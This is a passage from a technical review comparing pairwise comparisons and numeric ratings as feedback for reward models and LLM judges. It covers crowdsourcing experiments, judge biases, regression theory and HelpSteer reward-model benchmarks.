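In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the noise directly. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each. About half the workers gave every item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The rest saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. They then converted the ratings into comparisons and counted the mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake. The tasks on taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for those two the error is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

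| Task | Error when comparing | Error when converting ratings | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
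| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than rating in six of the seven tasks, with the largest gaps for circles and piano notes, which people judge by eye or ear. The small gap for spelling could easily be chance, because each of the two percentages comes from about 200 answers, which makes the standard error of their difference nearly 5 points.

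Comparisons and ratings took about equally long per answer. Workers who compared items finished in 44% to 73% of the time that raters took, but they gave about half as many answers because each answer covered two items. A single comparison still saves time when the aim is to find the better item in one pair, since it replaces two ratings. Ratings have an advantage for scoring many items, because each rating can be reused in every pair that includes that item.

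Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better final estimates, because each comparison also carries less information than a rating. The researchers drew five workers from each format, estimated a score for every item, and repeated this 100 times for the three tasks where it was possible. This time they used the ratings directly as numbers instead of converting them. The table shows the average squared error of the scores and their rank correlation with the truth, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one.

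| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Ratings had slightly lower squared error than comparisons on the spelling task, but the difference is well within the reported error margins. Comparisons produced a more accurate ordering in all three tasks, even though five workers supplied about half as many comparisons as ratings.

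### What the choice depends on

One might expect ratings to be better for small datasets and comparisons for large ones, or the reverse. Shah and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the size of the dataset doesn't matter. They considered the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimator on the hardest possible set of true scores. For n ratings of d items, with noise of standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is

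σ_c² · d/n.

For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, with noise of standard deviation σ, the error is a constant times σ² · d/n. The constant depends on how widely the true scores range relative to the noise. The error for ratings also contains the factor d/n, so which format is better depends only on the noise levels and the range of scores.

The theorem doesn't establish where the boundary lies. In the 2014 version, if true scores lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, the constant is proven only to lie between about 0.00002 and 10,000. The practical advice in that paper is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise in each.

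Unlike ratings, comparisons also need a well-chosen set of pairs. If workers compare items only along a chain (the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on), the errors accumulate from one end to the other. In the worst case, the total squared error then grows at least as fast as d³/n, compared with d²/n when workers compare every pair equally often.

Small differences in error rates could still be accidents of sampling, so *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the two kinds of data differ. The test compares how often each item beats each other item in two datasets, then shuffles the votes between the datasets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. It doesn't assume that the votes can be explained by giving each item a score. On six of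 the seven tasks, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from ratings, the p-value was 0.003. This suggests that people comparing items don't just rate each one and pick the higher number, but the test can't show which method is more accurate.

The same test would not be very useful on an ordinary preference dataset. Rastogi and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the preferences, one vote per pair from each source is not enough to detect even large differences in preference rates.

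### People judging art and AI responses

Most of the Mechanical Turk tasks had correct answers, and workers could take in each item quickly. Judging a painting or a page of advice is harder, and researchers usually have to measure agreement instead of accuracy. In the study of 150 Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The rank correlation between an individual expert and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s in an expert's ratings ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparing removed most of these differences. However, some experts declared ties far more often than others, and those who did tended to agree less with the group.

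*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the best-known study of conflicts between the two formats for language models. The researchers sampled five responses to each instruction from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons in which annotators could choose "equal". They then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether these matched the comparisons annotators had made directly.

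| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in both formats | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

The formats disagree on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other didn't. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

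To tell how much of this conflict comes from the format, we need to know how often people disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, people's ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time. Switching format changed the labels about as much as switching annotators did, so ordinary disagreement could account for most of the conflict. The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality than the others, which is what we would expect if the conflicts came from noise.

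The format may still change what people pay attention to. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Collecting more votes would not remove this kind of difference.

Collecting many judgements of each item removes much of the noise. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examines data from an earlier political-science study in which crowdworkers compared short texts and experts rated them. Each text appeared in about 20 to 40 comparisons. The rank correlation between scores fitted to the comparisons and the experts' ratings was 0.77 for fear of immigration in survey answers and 0.85 for negativity in campaign advertisements. The two formats therefore measured largely the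 same thing, even though different people made the judgements.

Asking the same person twice can also reveal noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for annotators who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator scored an answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 and then 54. In the 44 inconsistent cases that the paper classified, the average difference was about 35 points. These cases show how large the inconsistency can be but not how common it is. The earlier experiment with repeated comparisons showed a similar problem.

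Comparisons may also be slow when answers are long, because people have to read both. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate-level researchers compare answers to 50 questions. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of different strengths and 10.4 minutes when they came from the same model. On complex questions, verdicts differed between the two orders of presentation for a third of the pairs. Nobody timed ratings of the same answers, so the study doesn't show which format is faster.

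### How accurate and repeatable LLM judges are

People's advantage at comparing may not carry over to language models, which now produce many of the labels used in training. When Licht and colleagues asked several open models to place political texts on a scale from 1 to 9, the models overused a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. This loses information, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can recover some of it. Xu and colleagues took this kind of average for their image reward model.

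With this correction and five examples in the prompt, ratings ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did. For the advertisements, the rank correlation between Qwen 2.5 72B and the human scores was 0.92 with ratings and 0.87 with comparisons. The human scores came from comparisons, so the test was unlikely to favour ratings. However, in two of the three datasets, the same model's ratings were less accurate than its comparisons about the distances between texts, which matters if a reward model is to learn from those distances.

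A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged pairs of responses to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict, but about 30% of the tasks had no dissenting verdicts and 28% had more than one in five. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions on average to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

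When the same judges rated the responses separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate very small differences. This is plausible for the tasks where verdicts kept changing, but a judge that picked the same winner 50 times was responding to some consistent difference. The ratings may have missed differences that the comparisons detected because the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, near the top of the scale.

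### Features that distract a judge

A judge may consistently prefer one answer for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway LLM judges in each format. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and recorded which answer the judge preferred. They had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its facts. Across four open-weight judges, the rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they rated each answer separately.

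Part of this contrast may arise because the ratings were coarse. On a separate set of answers that followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave identical ratings 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. A judge that gives nearly everything the same rating will seldom change a rating for any reason. Some of the overturned comparisons may also be random, since Yagubyan's judges disagreed with their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time when nothing had changed.

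Another experiment addresses the first of these doubts. Tripathi and colleagues wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of a prompt's formatting instructions, then made those answers more assertive. The larger judges still rated the correct answer above the faulty one about as often as before, so they could detect the real fault despite the assertive tone. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they became much less accurate, particularly if the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. The result covers instructions that a program can check and may not extend to questions of taste, where an assertive tone could be part of what people want. The judges were also older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

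### Agreement between judges

More recent evidence favours comparisons. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how reliably LLM judges distinguish whole AI systems. Each judge may have its own leaning towards certain systems, and testing on more prompts doesn't average that out. If V is the variance in quality between systems and W is the variance of these leanings, the reliability of a single judge can't exceed

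V / (V + W),

however many prompts it sees. A value of 1 means that all judges would agree on how the systems compare, and 0.5 means that the judges' leanings vary as much as the systems do.

When nine judges rated 42 systems from 0 to 5 on prompts from four benchmarks, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the benchmark. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared 11 systems with a fixed baseline, seeing each pair in both orders, and the ceiling was 0.986. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for ratings was between 0.80 and 0.93. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from the choice of judges. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling for ratings, from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched prompts.

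These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Anand measured whether judges agree with one another, and a bias they all share doesn't reduce their agreement. If every judge prefers assertive answers when comparing, comparisons will be highly reliable and wrong in the same direction. Training a reward model on more such labels, or on labels from more judges, would teach it the bias more precisely.

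Comparisons are also subject to position bias. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, and up to 25 points more often for some systems. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points. The size of the problem depends on the judge. When Feng and colleagues reversed the order of 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias but doubles the number of judgements needed.

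Ratings also have a position bias, though it is less obvious than the one in comparisons. A judge with a scoring rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that models favour scores at particular places in the list. Shuffling the list a few times and averaging the scores reduced this bias for most models, but it brought the scores closer to human judgements mainly for the models with a strong bias.

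A developer could also train the judge to give compatible answers in both formats. *FairJudge* (2026) does this by having the judge both rate and compare the same responses, and rewarding it when the answers agree. This would remove the conflicts that Bansal and colleagues counted. But the answers can also agree because the distractions that affect the judge's comparisons have started to affect its ratings, so the developer would still need to check both against cases where the better answer is known.

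## When ratings are available, should the model fit scores or differences?

A developer who has collected ratings can train the model to output each rating or train it on pairs of rated responses to the same prompt. Converting ratings to pairs can lose information and, by the data-processing inequality, can't add any. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when ratings come from a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, the winner of a pair doesn't show which criteria each response met. If pairing still helps, it must be because it removes something that misleads the model.

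### Why developers turn ratings into pairs

Some reasons to fit differences are practical. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts and had GPT-4 rate them from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. They wanted to train one reward model on these ratings and on three datasets of comparisons, so they averaged the four qualities and turned the ratings into 340,025 pairs. Four responses per prompt give six possible pairs, or 383,802 in total, and the missing 11% were presumably ties.

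Their loss keeps some of the information about the size of each gap:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m),

where the margin m is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to at most 1 because the datasets use different scales. If the model gives the winner a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes for wider leads where the ratings differ more. The loss keeps falling after the lead passes m, however, so the margin doesn't fix the size of the reward gap.

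DPO needs a winner and a loser, and converting ratings into such pairs often discards the size of the score difference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version of UltraFeedback in which the response with the highest score wins and a random one of the other three loses. If the scores are 5, 4.75, 3 and 1, the pair gets the same label whether the loser scored 4.75 or 1. Such labels can also be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback agree with people only 59–68% of the time. Removing pairs that an independent reward model ranked the other way improved the trained models on almost all benchmarks.

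In mathematical reasoning, developers convert ratings into comparisons because they distrust the exact numbers. In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model searches for solutions by trying many continuations of each reasoning step. A continuation counts +1 if it reaches the correct answer and −1 if it doesn't, and the average is the step's Q-value. Suppose two steps lead to the correct answer 50% and 60% of the time, so their true Q-values are 0 and 0.2. After 16 independent attempts from each step, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, too large to order the steps reliably. But two steps with success rates of 90% and 10% have Q-values of 0.8 and −0.8, and noise will almost never reverse their order.

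Guan and colleagues therefore paired the two candidates with the highest Q-values at each step against the two with the lowest, and trained on the resulting four pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The winners also had to lead to a correct final answer and the losers to a wrong one. This procedure changes the data as well as the loss, because it leaves out the candidates in the middle, whose order is least certain. An improvement over fitting the Q-values directly could come from either change.

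### Mixed results

In an early experiment on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues tested both approaches by replacing the human raters with a program that knew the true reward. In one version, the program compared two clips of behaviour. In the other, it reported each clip's total reward, which the model learned to predict by minimising squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, even though the totals contain strictly more information. On the Atari games, the two versions often performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

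Christiano and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards were hard to predict because they varied so much in scale. In the Atari games, they clipped the rewards, which left little more than the sign. If so, comparisons helped by limiting the effect of very large rewards, and rescaling the rewards might have done the same. The experiment is from 2017 and used three to five runs per task, so it is mainly of historical interest.

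Other results that Lee and colleagues cite are also mixed. In studies from 2025 and 2026, training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings by quality. In ranking experiments from 2013, which method did better depended on how the model measured similarity between items. Lee and colleagues ask which properties of the data determine whether fitting scores or differences works better.

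### Ratings that depend on the prompt

Their theory starts with n prompts and k rated responses to each, nk ratings in all. The true reward has two parts:

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x).

The model can learn f, the part that depends on the response. The other part, b, is the same for every response to a prompt but can vary between prompts in any way. It affects the ratings but not which response is best.

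Lee and colleagues compare two ways of training. Value regression minimises the squared error between the model's score and the rating. Value difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt and minimises

[(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) − (s − s′)]²,

where r̂ is the model's score and s and s′ are the two ratings. Unlike a conversion into wins and losses, this keeps the size of each gap. The prompt's part b(x) is in both ratings, so it cancels.

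Suppose raters are harsh about medical questions and lenient about small talk, and each extra source a response cites is worth one point.

| Prompt | Sources cited | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question (harsh) | 3 | 2 |
| Medical question (harsh) | 4 | 3 |
| Small talk (lenient) | 1 | 7 |
| Small talk (lenient) | 2 | 8 |

If a model's only input is the number of sources, the line that best fits the four ratings is 9.5 − 1.8 × sources, so the model learns that citing sources makes a response worse. The slope is negative because the responses with the most sources are on the medical prompt, which was rated more harshly. The rating differences within each prompt are 3 − 2 = 1 and 8 − 7 = 1, so a model trained on them learns that each source adds one point.

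More data may not fix the mistake. Lee and colleagues construct a case with two equally common prompts and two responses, in which the better response is always worth one point more. On the harsh prompt the ratings are 1 and 0, and on the lenient prompt they are 7 and 6 (rescaled here to run from 0 to 8). The better response makes up three quarters of the data on the harsh prompt but only a quarter on the lenient one, so its average rating is 2.5, compared with 4.5 for the worse response. The model is limited to two options, these averages or the correct values of 1 and 0. The averages fit the ratings better, so as the number of prompts grows, value regression becomes almost certain to select them and rank the worse response higher on both prompts. With at least two ratings per prompt, the chance that difference regression fails on n prompts is at most (5/8)ⁿ, which is below 1 in 10,000 for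 20 prompts.

A real reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn that medical questions get low ratings. If it learned the offset b perfectly, fitting scores would no longer have this problem. But the prompt's text doesn't show everything that affects its ratings, such as how strict the rater is. If one person rates all the responses to a prompt, their strictness becomes part of b and cancels when the model fits differences, but how widely they spread their ratings does not cancel.

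UltraFeedback's ratings may have the same structure. Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together to keep its standards consistent. This helps within a prompt, but if GPT-4 was stricter on one prompt than on another, all four ratings for that prompt would have shifted down together.

### What the error bounds mean

Lee and colleagues prove how large the error can be when the model chooses from a finite list of M candidate functions. They measure the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, so only mistakes about the differences between responses count. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors inside the brackets, the error is at most

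scores: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/n + σ²/(nk)] · log(M/δ)

differences: [F²/n + (σ² + F·R)/(nk)] · log(M/δ).

Here ε is the mean squared error that remains even with the best candidate function and unlimited data. It arises when no candidate can reproduce the prompt's part b, and the second bound doesn't include it because differencing removes b. F is the largest absolute score any candidate can give, R is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings. R can be much larger than F because the ratings include b.

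A term divided by n rather than nk shrinks only when the developer adds prompts. Twenty ratings of responses to one harsh prompt all share the same harshness, so averaging them doesn't remove it. When the model fits scores, the term F·R is divided by n. When it fits differences, more ratings per prompt also reduce that term. The term F²/n remains in both bounds because extra responses to familiar prompts provide little information about new ones.

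Suppose F = 1, R = 10 and σ² = 1, with 1,000 prompts and 10 ratings for each. The bracketed term is 0.0111 for scores and 0.0021 for differences. Collecting 100 ratings per prompt would reduce the figure for differences to 0.0011, but the figure for scores only to 0.0110. These are upper limits, so fitting scores won't necessarily do worse on a particular dataset.

A small average error can still lead to bad choices if the best response is rare in the data. Lee and colleagues measure how bad the choices are by regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. If every response that could be chosen has at least a 1% chance of appearing in the data, they bound regret at about 20 times the root-mean-square error.

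The second bound also depends on a strong assumption, because errors don't cancel if they concern something that varies between responses, such as whether a medical claim is true. Training only on differences leaves each prompt's constant undetermined, so setting cut-offs still requires the ratings themselves.

### When fitting scores works better

Differencing can make learning harder for linear models, which multiply each feature of a response by a learned weight and add up the results. Lee and colleagues show this with two small examples.

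In the first example, there is one prompt and a single feature, which equals 1 for a common kind of response and 2 for a rare kind that makes up 1% of the data. The true weight is 3, so the two kinds have true scores of 3 and 6. A model that fits scores can learn the weight from the common kind alone and use it to predict the rare kind's score. A model that fits differences can learn the weight only from pairs that contain one response of each kind, which are about 2% of all pairs.

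This advantage depends on the linear model being exactly right. If the prompt adds 2 points to every rating, the common responses average 5. The gap between the two kinds is still 3, but value regression learns a weight of about 5 and overestimates it. Difference regression needs more data to find the gap, but the extra points don't bias it.

In the second example, fitting differences works better even though a linear model fits the rewards exactly. One feature marks a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the total, and the other is +1 or −1 depending on the response. Fitting scores requires learning a weight for the prompt feature from the few prompts that have it. Taking differences removes that feature, which doesn't affect the choice between responses, and half of all pairs still differ in the response feature.

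When a linear model is correct, the error bound for either method has the form

σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²,

apart from constants and logarithms, where N = nk. The dimension d is the number of features or, for differences, the number of independent ways in which features vary between responses to one prompt. The constant α is large when some informative features, or differences between features, are rare. In the first example it is 2.0 for scores and 7.1 for differences, and in the second it is 7.1 for scores and 1.4 for differences. Because α appears only in the term divided by N², it matters most when data are scarce.

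### How the winner changes

Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off on artificial data with 200 prompts and eight ratings for each. The responses fell into two groups, and the prompt determined which group was better. Most of the rated responses to a prompt came from one group. The researchers varied how often the other group appeared and how large the prompt-only part was relative to the typical size of the part the model had to learn.

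The table gives the regret from fitting scores minus the regret from fitting differences. A positive number means that differences did better.

| Share of ratings from the other group | No prompt-only part | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |

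In the second row, only about 15% of prompts had ratings from both groups. Fitting scores was still only slightly better when there was no prompt-only part, and fitting differences was clearly better once that part reached half the size of the learnable part. In the first row, no prompt had ratings from both groups, so the differences gave no information about which group was better. Value regression could still learn this from how ratings changed from prompt to prompt.

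In this experiment, wrongly fitting differences did very little harm as long as a few prompts included both groups, while wrongly fitting scores could do a lot. The outcome depends on whether the rated responses differ in the feature that determines quality. When Lee and colleagues made quality depend on a feature that varied freely within each prompt, the two methods did equally well, even though the responses were no more varied than before.

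A developer usually won't know how large the prompt-only part is, so Lee and colleagues also trained models on weighted mixtures of the two losses and chose the weight by testing on held-out prompts. They tested with the difference loss, because testing on the ratings themselves would reward a model for fitting the prompt-only part. The chosen mixture did nearly as well as the better of the two methods, except when the data never included both groups, a problem the held-out differences couldn't reveal either.

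### Tests with language models

The main test on real text used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including chat, mathematics and programming. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models supplied the ratings. Lee and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a linear scorer on the language model's internal representation of each response. They used 800 prompts for training, with 2 to 512 rated responses each, and the other 200 for testing. For each test prompt, the scorer picked one of the 1,000 responses, and its regret was the difference between the highest rating among them and the rating of its pick.

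With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret than fitting scores for all three reward models. With 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

These results are good evidence for developers who can have a model rate hundreds of responses. They are much weaker evidence when people give the ratings, since rating even 64 responses to each of the 800 prompts would take 51,200 ratings, and UltraFeedback has only four rated responses per prompt. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt may also be larger for a reward model than for people, because training on comparisons doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The experiment didn't measure that part, so it can't show that removing it caused the improvement.

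The theory and this experiment both use squared error on the gaps. They don't show that turning ratings into wins and losses and fitting Bradley–Terry would help, because that conversion also discards the sizes of the gaps. Lee and colleagues tried the conversion in a small test modelled on the work of Guan and colleagues. They trained scorers either on Q-values or on pairs made from them, then used each scorer to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition problems. With linear scorers, the search solved 16 problems after training on pairs and 15 after training on Q-values. With small neural networks, the figures were 13 and 10. They ran each search only once, and differences of one and three problems could easily be due to chance.

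## Reward models trained on comparisons and on ratings

To find out whether people's own comparisons contain information that their ratings miss, the same people have to rate and compare the same responses. Converting ratings into pairs can't show this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published such a dataset and trained reward models on both sets of labels.

### Two labels from the same people

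Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, and rated both responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, a correct answer was "much better" than an incorrect one, while "slightly better" was for equally correct answers that differed in minor points of clarity or formatting.

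Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues coded the strengths as 1, 2 and 3, with a sign for the direction, and averaged the three most similar labels. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which these three labels were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.489 for the raw comparisons and 0.878 after filtering. It was 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. Removing labels that disagree necessarily raises agreement, so these figures don't show that people compare more reliably than they rate.

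The comparisons closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do.

The figure is weak evidence by itself. Suppose annotators see no difference and call one response or the other "slightly better" at random. Three annotators will all agree 25% of the time. At least three will agree 62.5% of the time in a group of four, and always in a group of five, so keeping the three most similar labels can make random choices look like a consistent preference. Under the guidelines, annotators were also supposed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, which could make them agree without any difference in quality. Training on the labels is a better test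 of whether they contain new information.

### Three ways to use a graded comparison

Let Δ be the winner's lead, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), and let m be the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

plain: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(Δ).

The plain loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not use preference strength. The margin loss has the same form as the one used with UltraFeedback. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, gives one "much better" label the same weight as three "slightly better" labels.

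| Winner's lead | Strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | Much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly training changes the gap between two responses' scores. Suppose the model scores the loser 1 point higher than the winner. The margin loss has a slope of 0.88 if the winner was slightly better and 0.98 if it was much better, so it corrects a serious mistake only a little more strongly than a trivial one. The scaled loss has slopes of 0.73 and 2.19. The margin loss also keeps widening the gap substantially for some pairs that are already in the right order. When a "much better" response leads by 3 points, its slope is still 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the scaled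 loss.

The scaled loss can also change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose 60% of raters find A slightly better than B, and 40% find B much better than A. The plain loss gives A the higher reward. The scaled loss gives A a total weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B a total weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so B's reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each pair has a single combined label, so this reweighting can happen only across similar pairs. Like the margin loss, the scaled loss doesn't make the reward gap match the stated strength of preference.

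### Scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained the models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model is correct when it gives the better response the higher score.

| Labels and loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 | – |
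| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Ratings turned into comparisons, scaled | – | 92.9 |

The ratings model and the best comparison model trained directly from Llama did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference. The results for the scaled loss support this conclusion, but those for the margin loss don't, because it also uses preference strength but did no better than the plain loss when training started from Llama.

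Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result. Replacing the comparisons in the second stage with ratings converted into comparisons gave no improvement over the ratings model, which suggests that the direct comparisons contained information that the ratings did not. Reversing the stages gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues think this is because a comparison model's outputs are far outside the 0–4 scale, so the errors are very large when training on ratings begins.

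Wang and colleagues raised the best score to 94.1 by extrapolating the change in the network's weights between the two training stages. On RewardBench, the final model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one. The final model started from the ratings model, whose outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Training on comparisons didn't preserve that scale, since comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards. They therefore recommend ratings models for filtering data and comparison models for reinforcement learning.

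Most of the gaps in the table are too small to support firm conclusions. With 2,985 test items and 93% accuracy, the standard error of one score is about half a point. The differences between models are somewhat less noisy because all the models were tested on the same items. But removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 93.3, a bigger change than the gap between ratings and scaled comparisons. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among up to four saved versions of each model.

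The training wasn't fully matched either. The ratings model was trained for two passes through the ratings, while the comparison models were trained for one pass through the filtered pairs because a second caused overfitting. Annotators also rated both responses together before comparing them, so the ratings were not made in isolation and the comparisons may partly repeat them. Ratings and comparisons often conflicted when Bansal and colleagues collected them separately, so HelpSteer2-Preference may understate how much the choice of format matters.

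The study also trained language models with DPO. Direct comparisons scored higher than converted ratings, with 52.8 against 47.7 on Arena-Hard and 40.4 against 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Strength made almost no difference on Arena-Hard, where the DPO versions of the three losses scored between 52.6 and 52.9. Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal method, by contrast, did slightly better than DPO. All the study's DPO models scored below the original Llama model's 55.7.

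### Newer benchmarks

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that RewardBench can no longer distinguish the best reward models, because the leading ones score above 95% and formatting reveals some of the answers. In the mathematics items, for instance, correct solutions put the answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it after a heading.

RM-Bench pairs a correct response with a version containing a deliberate error, sometimes in a single word. On its hard items, the incorrect response is also longer or more elaborately formatted. A reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench got 70.7% on RM-Bench overall and 48.0% on the hard items, slightly worse than guessing.

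Wang and colleagues also trained a newer Llama model on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons alone, with the scaled loss. It scored 77.3% overall and 64.5% on the hard items. This result casts doubt on whether the benefit of combining ratings and comparisons extends beyond RewardBench. It doesn't show that the ratings stage was harmful, because the two models also had different starting points and only the older one used extrapolation.

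The new dataset can't settle the question because it contains no ratings. It has 40,476 graded comparisons covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Models trained on different parts of it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues then used three reward models to train the same language model, which scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard beforehand.

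| Reward model | RM-Bench | Trained language model on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| English and code comparisons | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual comparisons | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Older model from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7% | 80.7 |

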